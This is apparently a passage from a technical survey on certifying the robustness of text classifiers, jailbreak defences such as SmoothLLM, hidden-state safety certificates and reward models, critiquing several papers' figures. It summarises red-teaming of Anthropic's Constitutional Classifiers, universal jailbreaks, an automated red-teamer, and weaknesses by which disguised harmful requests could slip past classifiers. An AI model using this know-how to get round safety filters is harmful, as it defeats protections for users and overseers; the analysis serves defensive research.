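Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method, LipsLev, certifies a text with a single run and no random sampling. It works for a simple kind of convolutional classifier that turns each character into a vector, applies the same small filter at every position, adds up the results, and computes the class scores from the sum. An insertion shifts every later character by one place, but the shift alone has no effect because the filter is the same everywhere and the sum ignores order. The sum can therefore change only through the few windows, the short stretches of text the filter covers, that contain the edit.

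To multiply Lipschitz constants layer by layer, the method needs a distance that also applies to the vectors inside the network. It uses a version of edit distance in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length and replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them. For the margin between two classes, the bound is then the product of three factors:

- the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater;
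- for each convolutional layer, the sum of the norms of the filter's matrices, one for each position in the window;
- the size of the difference between the two classes' final weight vectors.

Dividing the margin by this product and rounding down gives the certified number of edits. For example, with a margin of 2.7 and a product of 1, up to two edits cannot change the classification. Abad Rocamora and colleagues divided each layer by its constant during training to keep the product at 1 or below.

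They tried three norms on each of four datasets. The table shows the norm with the best clean accuracy, except for SST-2 and Fake-News, where it shows the one with the most certificates at two edits. They also tested every text one edit away from each input, which gives the exact share of inputs robust to a single edit.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust to 1 edit (exact) | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Time, exhaustive | Time, LipsLev |
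| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG-News (topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 29 s | 0.010 s |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% | 2.3 s | 0.002 s |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% | 130 s | 0.005 s |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 979 s | 0.014 s |

The Fake-News figures come from only 50 texts. On the other three datasets, LipsLev certified between about 40% and 60% of the texts that were robust to one edit, so the bound is fairly loose. The constraint on the layers also lowers accuracy. On SST-2 validation data, a similar network with ordinary training reached 86% to 89% accuracy but gave no certificates. The constrained networks reached 63% to 67%, compared with about 56% for giving every review the same label.

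Exhaustive testing is a reasonable option for certifying text against a single edit. It is sound and complete for any classifier, including a transformer. The largest one-edit neighbourhood in AG-News had 85,686 texts, fewer than the 100,000 samples that smoothing often uses. With two edits, the number rises into the billions.

LipsLev does not extend to the transformers that most safety classifiers use, because standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant and nobody has a useful bound on how much changing one character can alter a tokenizer's output. Huang and colleagues describe LipsLev's accuracy and guarantees as significantly lower than those of smoothing.

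### The SmoothLLM certificate

SmoothLLM, a defence for chatbots, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. A majority vote decides whether to return a refusal or an ordinary answer. Its certificate applies to a particular adversarial string added to a harmful request and assumes that the string stops working whenever at least k of its characters change.

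Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama2 and Vicuna. The attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it did not reach zero. They therefore assume only that a string is (k, ε)-unstable: when at least k of its characters change, it still works with probability at most ε. (Here k counts characters and ε is a probability, not an input error.)

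The same counting as before gives the probability that a given number of changed characters fall inside the string. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt has 240 characters, the string takes up 100 of them, and the defence changes 24. At least 6 of the 24 fall inside the string with probability 0.978. If ε = 0.05, each copy is harmless with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93. A majority vote then succeeds with probability at least 0.986 for three copies and more than 0.9999 for ten, if a tie counts as a success.

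These last figures assume that the copies fail independently and that ε = 0.05 for the string in question. But Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from success rates over a collection of strings. An average of 5% could mean that each string survives 5% of the time, or that one string in twenty survives almost every time, in which case more copies don't help against that string.

The values also depend on the type of attack and on how the defence changes characters. For Llama2, the fitted curve falls to 5% at 6 characters when the changes are scattered, but at 28 when they are consecutive, which is more than the 24 that the defence changes in the example. Attacks that work through the meaning of a request are less sensitive to character changes than attacks that depend on an exact string, so their success rate falls more slowly and levels off higher.

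The result helps estimate how well SmoothLLM will handle known attacks. It covers only strings that satisfy the assumption, and an attacker can look for strings that don't, so it is not a worst-case certificate of the kind derived above.

### A printed condition that is too weak

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply subset sampling to a language model's decision to refuse or comply. Each sample keeps the system prompt and chat template fixed but lets the model attend to only k of the N tokens in the user's message. Because ordinary models do badly on such fragments, the researchers fine-tune Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful requests from partial text. They call this noise-augmented alignment tuning.

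The paper's theorem and algorithm both certify r changed tokens when the vote gap exceeds 1 − 2ρ, which is too low by 1. The paper's own proof and the derivation above both give 2(1 − ρ). With N = 100, k = 10 and a unanimous vote, the printed threshold would certify up to 90 changed tokens, although the earlier example shows that seven can flip the decision.

The next table compares the median certified radius reported in the paper with the largest radius that the proved condition allows for any vote. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

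| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest provable radius | MMLU accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70%. At that rate a single changed token requires a gap of 1.4, so the proof certifies nothing.

The radii reported at 70% are larger than even the printed condition allows. If all 100,000 samples agree, the 99.9% lower confidence limit on the vote share is 0.999931, so the condition requires ρ above 0.000069. For eight changed tokens, ρ is at most 0.3⁸, or 0.000066, so the radius cannot exceed seven. The paper reports a median of 8 in one table and an average of 14.6 in another. The two tables also give different accuracies on harmless questions at this setting, 67.9% and 94.1%.

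The paper has two smaller problems. Its definition of the attacker includes insertions and deletions, but its proof covers only substitutions because it compares texts of the same length. It also calls the certificate deterministic, although the vote comes from random samples.

Under one gradient-based attack, the success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This drop was measured in tests and does not depend on the theorem, and the certificate adds no guarantee at the recommended setting. A sound certificate would require keeping only about 10% of the tokens, which ruins the model's answers to ordinary questions. A separate filter could classify the fragments and take a vote while the main model reads the whole prompt, if the filter can still recognise harmful requests from so little text.

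### Edits and meaning

A larger certified radius is not always better, because a certificate for a few edits can cover a reversal of meaning and miss a harmless paraphrase, as the earlier example of the two medicines showed.

Subset sampling makes a classifier insensitive to single-word substitutions that reverse a text's meaning. If each sample keeps 10% of the tokens, any given word is missing from 90% of the samples, so replacing "never" with "always" can change any label's share of the vote by at most 0.1.

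The problem is probably less serious for long prompts, where the harmful request spans many words and no single edit makes it harmless. Edit certificates are also well suited to typing errors and meaningless added strings. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

One remedy is to count only substitutions that preserve meaning, as the early synonym methods did. The guarantee then depends on the synonym list, and words that are synonyms in one sentence may not be in another. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses synonyms to make better samples. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The method then replaces random words with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by embedding similarity, and counts votes only from the largest group. The aim is to discard samples whose meaning has drifted.

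Their condition is a vote gap above 2γ(1 − ρ), where γ lies between 0 and 1 and represents how reliably the replacements restore the meaning. With γ = 1 this is the standard condition. A smaller γ gives larger radii, but it needs its own proof for every change an attacker could make. Three features of the method also make it hard to apply the standard derivation:

- The radius counts changes to the shortened text. One edit to the original could alter which words survive the shortening and so count as several.
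- The derivation requires that hidden words have no effect on a sample. If the replacement is a synonym of the hidden word, changing that word can change the sample even when its position is not among those kept.
- An edit can change which group is largest. If the method discards half the samples, a given number of changed votes is also twice as large a share of those that remain.

Wang and colleagues report larger certified radii and less computation than earlier methods, but their radii are hard to compare with those from plain subset sampling until these points are resolved.

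A method with "semantic" in its name doesn't necessarily measure distance by meaning. Certified Semantic Smoothing, by Cheng and colleagues, measures its radius in changed tokens. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models*, by Balasundaram and colleagues, uses "smoothing" in an older sense. It reduces error in next-word prediction by using information from contexts with similar embeddings, and doesn't certify robustness.

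One of its theorems could still help build a certificate based on meaning. If two contexts have vectors a distance D apart, and no word vector is longer than L, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-word distributions is at most 2LD. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any particular next word then differs by at most √(LD). For a language model that filters text by answering "safe" or "unsafe", L = 1 and D = 0.02 would limit the change in either answer's probability to about 0.14. A certificate for paraphrases would also require a proof that every faithful paraphrase moves the context vector by at most D, and no such proof exists for current models.

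## Certifying a safety classifier on its internal representations

A certificate for text edits does not account for meaning, and nobody has a useful bound on how a change in the text propagates through a large transformer. *Beyond Red-Teaming*, by Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, avoids both problems by certifying only the classifier's final step and leaving the transformer unverified. The certificate covers a region of internal vectors that represents harmful content.

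These vectors are hidden states, which the transformer computes for each token. The classifier uses the one that combines information from the whole text, which belongs to the first token in BERT and the last in GPT-2 and Llama. From this hidden state h, the classifier computes a raw score z = w · h + b, where w and b are fixed by training, and then applies the sigmoid σ to get the score σ(z). To certify the classifier, we must prove that every hidden state in the region has a score σ(z) above the blocking threshold t. This claim doesn't include the input error ε because the region replaces it.

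### The lowest score in a box

The sigmoid always rises, so σ(z) is above t exactly when z is above ln(t/(1 − t)). We therefore need only the lowest raw score in the region. In a box, each coordinate hᵢ ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ independently of the others, so we can minimise each term wᵢhᵢ separately. A positive weight gives its lowest value at lᵢ and a negative weight at uᵢ:

**z_min = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ).**

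The box is certified if σ(z_min) is above t. Otherwise, the corner where the minimum occurs is a counterexample, so the test is sound and complete for the box. The test takes one or two multiplications per coordinate.

Suppose w = (2, −1), b = 0, and the box has h₁ between 0.5 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The lowest values of 2h₁ and −h₂ are 1 and −0.4, so z_min is 0.6 and the lowest score is about 0.65. The box is therefore certified at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

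A box aligned with the original axes fits a slanted cloud of points badly, so Kezins and colleagues use singular value decomposition to rotate the axes to follow the directions in which the harmful examples vary most. Rotating w in the same way leaves every raw score unchanged, so this step adds no error.

### Distance to the decision plane

The hidden states that score exactly t form a flat plane, and the distance from h to that plane is

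**r = |w · h + b − ln(t/(1 − t))| / ‖w‖₂.**

The raw score is 1.3 at the centre of the box above, h = (0.75, 0.2). Since ‖w‖₂ is √5, the radius is 0.58 for a threshold of 0.5 and 0.20 for a threshold of 0.7. If we measure changes by the largest shift in any one coordinate, we divide by the sum of the absolute weights instead, which gives 0.43 for a threshold of 0.5.

The certified radius is exact for any linear probe, unlike most radii in the earlier sections. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes w · h + b from a language model's internal vector h.

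### Coverage under a fitted distribution

The study's other method replaces the box with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of normal distributions fitted to the hidden states of harmful examples. Component c has weight π_c, mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c. A linear function of a normally distributed vector is also normal, so within that component the raw score has mean m_c = w · μ_c + b and standard deviation s_c = √(wᵀΣ_c w). The coverage is the share of the mixture that scores above the threshold:

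**coverage = sum over c of π_c · Φ((m_c − ln(t/(1 − t))) / s_c).**

With a threshold of 0.8, the raw score must exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. For a single component with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the coverage is Φ(0.81), or about 0.79.

### How well the regions captured harm

Kezins and colleagues trained their three classifiers on AEGIS 2.0, a dataset made for training guardrails, but built the regions from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech. To check the regions, they built them from 9,900 harmful examples and tested them on 100 other harmful examples and 100 harmless ones.

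The single box for GPT-2 contained 83% of the held-out harmful examples, while the one for Llama-3.1-8B contained only 23%. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads its representations of harm over a wide area. The number of dimensions alone could explain much of the difference. In any given coordinate, a new example has a 2/9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. If the coordinates were independent, a box would contain about 86% of new examples in 768 dimensions, the size of the smaller GPT-2, and 44% in Llama's 4,096. Fitting the axes to the same examples would lower both figures.

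GPT-2's box also had a precision of only 56%. Kezins and colleagues describe precision as the share of harmless examples left outside the region, but it usually means the share of captured examples that are harmful. The box contained 44 of the 100 harmless examples if the figure follows their description, or about 65 if it follows the usual meaning. A certificate for this box would have been undesirable, because the classifier would have had to block every harmless example inside it.

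They also grouped the examples into dense clusters and drew a box around each cluster. For GPT-2, this raised precision to about 65% but lowered the share of harm captured to about 61%. For Llama, it raised the share captured to at most 28% and lowered precision from 89% to about 64%. BERT's boxes had precision near 100%, but the clustered boxes captured less harm than the single box.

The mixtures were more flexible. With a diagonal covariance matrix, which ignores correlations between coordinates, Llama's mixture captured up to 97% of the held-out harm. The design guarantees a figure close to this because the region's boundary was the 5th percentile of the mixture's density.

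### Why every box failed

For the final certificates, Kezins and colleagues used all 10,000 harmful examples and two thresholds per classifier. The "optimal" threshold gives the best balance between catching harmful test examples and passing harmless ones. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score of any harmful test example, so it catches all 100 of them. Every box failed at both thresholds for all three classifiers, whether the researchers used one box or several.

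They call these failures "safety holes" and report that some of the harmful examples used to build the regions scored far below the pessimistic thresholds. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT (threshold 0.13), 0.002 for GPT-2 (0.15) and 0.003 for Llama (0.80). They take this as evidence that the failures are real and not just a result of drawing the boxes too large.

The classifiers do miss known harmful content, but running them on the 10,000 examples would have revealed this without a verifier and identified the missed texts. A single box contains every example used to build it, so verification fails if even one of them scores below the threshold. With clustering, some isolated examples can fall outside every box, so a low-scoring example explains a failed verification only if it lies inside one.

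The boxes might well have failed even without any low-scoring examples. Suppose each of 768 uncorrelated coordinates has a standard deviation of 1, and the box extends 4 standard deviations from the centre, about as far as the most extreme of 10,000 normal draws. If all the weights are the same size, the raw score at the worst corner is 4√768, or about 111, of its own standard deviations below its average, while the lowest-scoring example would be only about 4 below. The gap is smaller when a few weights are much larger than the rest. Still, there is no evidence that any text produces a hidden state near such a corner.

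A tighter convex region doesn't help much either. The tightest is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the examples' hidden states. The raw score of a weighted average is the same weighted average of the examples' raw scores, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Certifying the hull is therefore equivalent to checking that every example passes. Certifying a box is a stronger claim only because the box also contains hidden states outside the hull.

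It would be more informative to remove the examples that score below the threshold, rebuild the boxes around the rest and test again. A box that passed would extend the guarantee to hidden states that no known example produces. A failure could come from a real gap in the classifier or from an empty corner of the box, and the test would not show which.

### What the coverage figures mean

The table shows the mixture coverage alongside each classifier's results on the 100 harmful and 100 harmless test examples. The counts are calculated from the precision and recall that Kezins and colleagues report.

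| Classifier and threshold | Harmful blocked | Harmless blocked | Mixture coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, optimal (0.48) | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT, pessimistic (0.13) | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2, optimal (0.37) | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2, pessimistic (0.15) | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both (0.80) | 100 | 3 | 80% |

The pessimistic thresholds improve coverage but would block too many harmless inputs for most uses. With them, BERT blocks 59 of the 100 harmless examples and GPT-2 blocks 83.

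Coverage is a probability under a fitted model, not a worst-case bound. A normal distribution has no lowest value, so some of it always lies below the threshold and BERT's 100% must be rounded. At least one of the 10,000 harmful examples scored 0.070, below BERT's pessimistic threshold of 0.13. As with the average behind the SmoothLLM estimate, a classifier could also have 90% coverage and still miss every example of one kind of harm.

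The fitted models may also describe the scores poorly. If 20% of harmful content scored below Llama's threshold, the chance that 100 randomly chosen harmful examples would all score at or above it is about two in ten billion. For BERT, a true share of 55% would almost never produce 86 out of 100. Choosing the thresholds on the same test examples makes the test results look slightly better, but not enough to explain these gaps. Either the test examples were not typical of the 10,000, or the mixtures are a poor fit.

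Llama's diagonal covariance may be part of the explanation. Kezins and colleagues used it because a full covariance matrix needs far more examples than dimensions, and they warn that the diagonal version may underestimate the spread. It can also overestimate the spread. If two coordinates always rise and fall together and have weights of 1 and −1, their contributions cancel in the raw score, but the diagonal model adds their variances.

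BERT's mixture has a single component with a full covariance matrix, so its coverage depends only on the mean and variance of the 10,000 raw scores. A skewed set of scores with the same mean and variance could have a very different share above the threshold. Counting the scores above the threshold would give that share without any assumption about their distribution.

### From hidden states back to text

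Suppose a harmful message has a hidden state 0.58 from the decision plane. The certificate then covers every rewording that moves the hidden state by less than 0.58, but we can't tell which rewordings those are without knowing how far each one moves it. The known Lipschitz bounds for transformers are far too large to help. We could run the classifier on a particular rewording, but then we would have its score and wouldn't need the certificate. The certificate would be most valuable for texts that nobody has tried, but we can't apply it to them because we don't know where their hidden states lie.

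Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only the final layer and gives no guarantee about the transformer. It therefore misses what is probably the more serious failure, in which the transformer maps a disguised harmful request to a hidden state far from the certified region. The request gets through even though the certificate still holds. Smoothing over random deletions does cover the transformer, but only against edits.

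When a box fails, the method finds a hidden state that scores too low but can't turn it back into text, so developers have no new example to train on. Kezins and colleagues add that the regions cover only the kinds of harm in the examples. Their examples came from hate speech, so the certificates don't cover weapons, privacy or self-harm.

A radius r in hidden space is more directly useful when the error arises in the hidden state, for instance because a system stores that state at lower precision. We then know the size of the error and can compare it with r.

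### The evidence behind deployed classifiers

The published evidence on deployed safety classifiers comes from measured error rates and from red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get past the safeguards. The best-documented are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Developers write rules for permitted and forbidden content, have a language model generate examples from the rules, and train the classifiers on those examples.

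*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a prototype through a bounty programme. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, no participant had obtained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. An updated version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

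In a public trial soon afterward, however, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the system and four of them got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of the four strategies to be a universal jailbreak. The trial gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker would get.

The radius formula fits one component of the 2026 version, a linear probe that reads the protected model's internal vectors from every layer and screens every exchange (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). The probe averages its raw scores over recent tokens, so if each token's vector moves by at most ρ, the averaged raw score moves by at most ‖w‖₂ρ.

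That would certify only the screening step. When the probe's score is high enough, the system passes the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and computes

**final raw score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · second classifier.**

The second term depends on another transformer, for which no comparable bound exists. A certificate for the probe could guarantee that an exchange goes to the second stage, but not that the system blocks it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output. Proving this would require the same missing bound on the transformer.

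Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that red-teamers found in each. A vulnerability is high-risk if a single attack gets the system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
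| One classifier that reads both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The newest system has the lowest rate and refused only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, but its rate is based on just one vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time if the attempts were independent. The data are insufficient to distinguish the newest system's rate from those of the two in the middle. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the newest system in about 1,700 hours. The bounty programme found none for the third system in the table either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

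智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) reports on Anvil, a red-teaming system that Anthropic built on Claude. In biology tests, Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 settings and matched them in the other. Hours of human testing are therefore a poor guide to what a stronger search would find.

Other recent figures are measurements of the same general kind:

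- Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 trials on a benchmark of cyber operations for users without special access. The trials covered only ten challenges, with five attempts at each. In Anvil's own cyber tests, it got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model within three and a half hours, though these were not necessarily the same safeguards.
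- Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a monitoring system in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. On Claude Fable 5 it flagged 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Harmful conversations that both systems miss don't appear in these figures.

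Companies still do much of this testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Some failures also occur outside the classifier. In the first bounty programme, one apparent universal jailbreak came from an error in the surrounding software, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a case in which the classifiers were not running.

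## Reward models: measured sensitivity, certified rankings and optimisation

A reward model's scores matter because they let developers compare different responses to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to pick the best of several responses and to train a language model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

### Offset and scale

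Most language reward models learn from pairs of responses through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. For a prompt x and responses a and b,

**P(a person prefers a to b) = σ(s(x, a) − s(x, b)),**

where σ is the sigmoid. Training minimises the average of −ln P for the responses that people chose.

The formula depends only on the gap between scores, so adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, even if that number differs from prompt to prompt. A typing error in the prompt might raise the scores of all its responses by 5 without altering any preference, yet a bound on the change in raw score would have to be at least 5. A certificate for a reward model should therefore bound the change in the gap. If each score can move by at most η, the gap can move by at most 2η, but a direct bound on the gap's change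 may be much smaller because changes shared by both scores cancel.

Training also only loosely determines the scale of the scores. In principle, a gap of 2 means an 88% chance that a person prefers a. But if the data contain one judgement per pair and the model already ranks every pair correctly, scaling up all the scores lowers the loss further. Doubling a gap from 2 to 4 cuts the loss on that pair from 0.13 to 0.02. The final scale then depends on details such as how long training ran.

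Reward models score responses on very different scales. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts two scores as equivalent if they are within a chosen tolerance, which is 10 for two Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM. A score error of 0.1 would be negligible for the Skywork models but larger than the tolerance for ArmoRM. So η means little until we divide it by the spread of the scores, for instance their standard deviation among responses to the same prompt.

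### When a ranking is certain to survive

If the score has Lipschitz constant L and the input for each response can change by at most ε, then each score can change by at most η = Lε. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2η, so the ranking cannot change if the gap exceeds 2Lε. This gives a certified radius of gap/(2L), or gap/L if only one of the two inputs can change. For the robot-arm reward model with L = 2 and ε = 0.10, the ranking of two trajectories is certified if their scores differ by more than 0.4.

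The radius is small when human preference between two responses is close. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 75% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1, which gives a radius of 0.55 if L = 1. A 55% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.2, which gives a radius of 0.1.

With more than two responses, the top choice cannot change if its lead over the runner-up exceeds 2Lε, and the full order cannot change if every gap between adjacent scores exceeds 2Lε. If 64 responses have scores spread evenly over a range of 6, adjacent scores are about 0.095 apart, so certifying the full order requires Lε to be below about 0.048, less than 1% of the range.

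### Rankings under harmless rewording

Since no useful L is available for a large transformer, most of what we know about language reward models comes from tests. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, started from RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse response. They altered the text in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged:

- **Templates** change the text in a fixed way, for example by putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and response. One of them inserts the better response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it.
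- **Naturalistic changes** imitate ordinary noise. They include paraphrases by a language model, five rounds of translation into Spanish and back, typing errors, and letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets.
- **Changes for one kind of task** include renaming the variables in a program and putting a jailbreak prompt around a harmful request.

Quotation marks around a response arguably make its style worse, so adding them to both responses should lower both scores about equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

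Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, under 28 changes to the RewardBench inputs. All lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. In RewardBench's maths problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut a model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had partly learned to recognise the format. The classifier-style model with the highest accuracy on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

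Some changes barely affected accuracy but shifted the raw scores a great deal. Part of that shift may be a harmless shared offset, but Wu and colleagues warn that large score shifts could destabilise reinforcement learning.

They also trained a more robust reward model on rated responses. For each response y with human rating r and paraphrase y′, the training loss was

**(s(x, y) − r)² + α · (s(x, y) − s(x, y′))²,**

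with α = 10. The second term penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Category | Standard model, original text | Standard model, altered text | Robust model, original text | Robust model, altered text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
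| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the drop in accuracy on harder chat roughly halved, from 16.6 points to 8.7. However, more than half of that improvement comes from the robust model's lower accuracy on the original text. In the safety category, the robust model is worse on both versions of the text, and its drop is smaller only because its accuracy on the original is lower. Wu and colleagues suggest that it does worse on safety because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

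Paraphrase training barely reduced the accuracy drop from paraphrasing on harder chat, from 6.6 to 6.4 points, and the drop on reasoning rose from 4.9 to 5.5. The drop from the other changes shrank in every category. A language-model judge still preferred the robust model's results in up to 59% of comparisons when each reward model picked the best of 64 responses or supplied responses for further training.

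All these figures are lower bounds on the worst case. Wu and colleagues designed the changes by hand without looking at any particular model, and they expect changes optimised against a model to do more damage.

### A statistical test for sensitivity

*Reward Auditor* tests whether a kind of change systematically weakens a reward model's preferences. For each pair of responses, it computes the Bradley–Terry probability of the better response before and after the change, and takes the difference. Two numbers summarise the differences over N pairs:

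- **The effect size** is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.
- **The p-value** measures how easily chance could produce such a result. If the change had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The program therefore flips the signs at random B times and counts the c cases in which the test statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1).

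A reward model fails if the p-value is below a chosen level and the effect size is above a chosen margin. The second condition matters because, with enough pairs, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. The framework covers ten kinds of change and adjusts for the number of tests, since ten tests would produce more false alarms than one.

Using the gap between two scores removes the arbitrary offset, but the scale still matters. A change that halves a gap from 20 to 10 lowers the probability by less than 0.0001, so the test would barely detect it.

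Passing the test also doesn't guarantee robustness for any individual pair, because an average can hide rare failures. Suppose a change lowers the probability by 0.02 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, giving an effect size of 0.1. A change that cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 for 1% of pairs and leaves the rest untouched also has an effect size of 0.1. An attacker would only need to find that 1%. If a change strengthens half of the preferences and weakens the other half equally, the mean is zero and the model passes.

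### Different scores for equally good responses

The tests above compare versions of the same response. Viswanathan and colleagues look at responses that differ in content but are equally good, such as two correct answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". They split accuracy into discriminative ability, the share of good–bad pairs in which the good response scores clearly higher, and specificity, the share of equally good pairs whose scores are within 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt.

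A reward model can rank perfectly and still have low specificity. Suppose quality is a whole number, and the score is that number plus noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Every better response then scores higher than every worse one, but the probability that two responses of equal quality score within e of each other is only e(2 − e), which is 19% for e = 0.1.

The next table shows results on a subset of the RewardBench 2 benchmark where prompts can have several correct answers. "Grouped" refers to a remedy that gives similar responses the same reward.

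| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Specificity, raw | Discriminative ability, grouped | Specificity, grouped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 97.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 96.0% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 82.6% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 56.0% |

The raw models separated more than half of the supposedly equal pairs. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because Viswanathan and colleagues also treat all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad, and some are surely worse than others.

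The program scores each response four times, each time with a random 2% of the network's internal values switched off, and uses the variation between the scores to estimate the model's uncertainty. It uses this estimate to group responses whose scores are probably equivalent, then uses each group's rank as the reward.

Grouping often helped in reinforcement learning. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 77.5% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. After training with GRM, it scored 43.5% using raw rewards and 63.0% using grouped rewards. With ArmoRM, it scored 53.0% using raw rewards and 77.8% using grouped rewards. Viswanathan and colleagues count 10 clear improvements in 24 comparisons and no clear losses. In one of the other 14, average accuracy on a maths test fell from 51.6% to 33.4%, but they did not count this as a loss because the three runs differed so much.

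These spurious differences are a separate problem from input instability. Two equally good answers can be many edits apart, so a reward model with a small Lipschitz constant can still score them differently. Grouping can make certification harder. A slight change in raw score may move a response near the edge of a group by a whole level. The groups also depend on all the responses in the batch, so altering one response can change the rewards of others. A bound on the raw score therefore doesn't apply to the grouped reward.

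### A certificate for the last layer's weights

The certified radius of Ono and colleagues is the closest published result to a certificate for a language reward model, but it covers changes to the final layer's weights, not to the input.

The reward model computes a feature vector hⱼ for each of K responses to a prompt and scores it as w · hⱼ + b. Training uses the advantage Aⱼ, the response's score minus the group's average score. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so a wrong sign pushes the language model in the wrong direction. The radius follows in three steps:

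1. The constant b cancels, which leaves Aⱼ = w · (hⱼ − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average feature vector.
2. If w changes by a vector v, then Aⱼ changes by v · (hⱼ − h̄). For a v of length τ, this is at most τ‖hⱼ − h̄‖, and the worst v points along hⱼ − h̄ or directly against it.
3. The sign is therefore safe as long as τ is below **Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖**.

With an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 10 from the average feature vector, the radius Δⱼ is 0.5/10 = 0.05. If the weights may be off by τ = 0.02, the advantage could shrink to 60% of its value (1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6). Ono and colleagues use this worst-case value in training, which reduces the influence of responses whose advantage could change sign with a small error in the weights. Where Δⱼ is smaller than τ, the factor 1 − τ/Δⱼ is negative and the update reverses direction.

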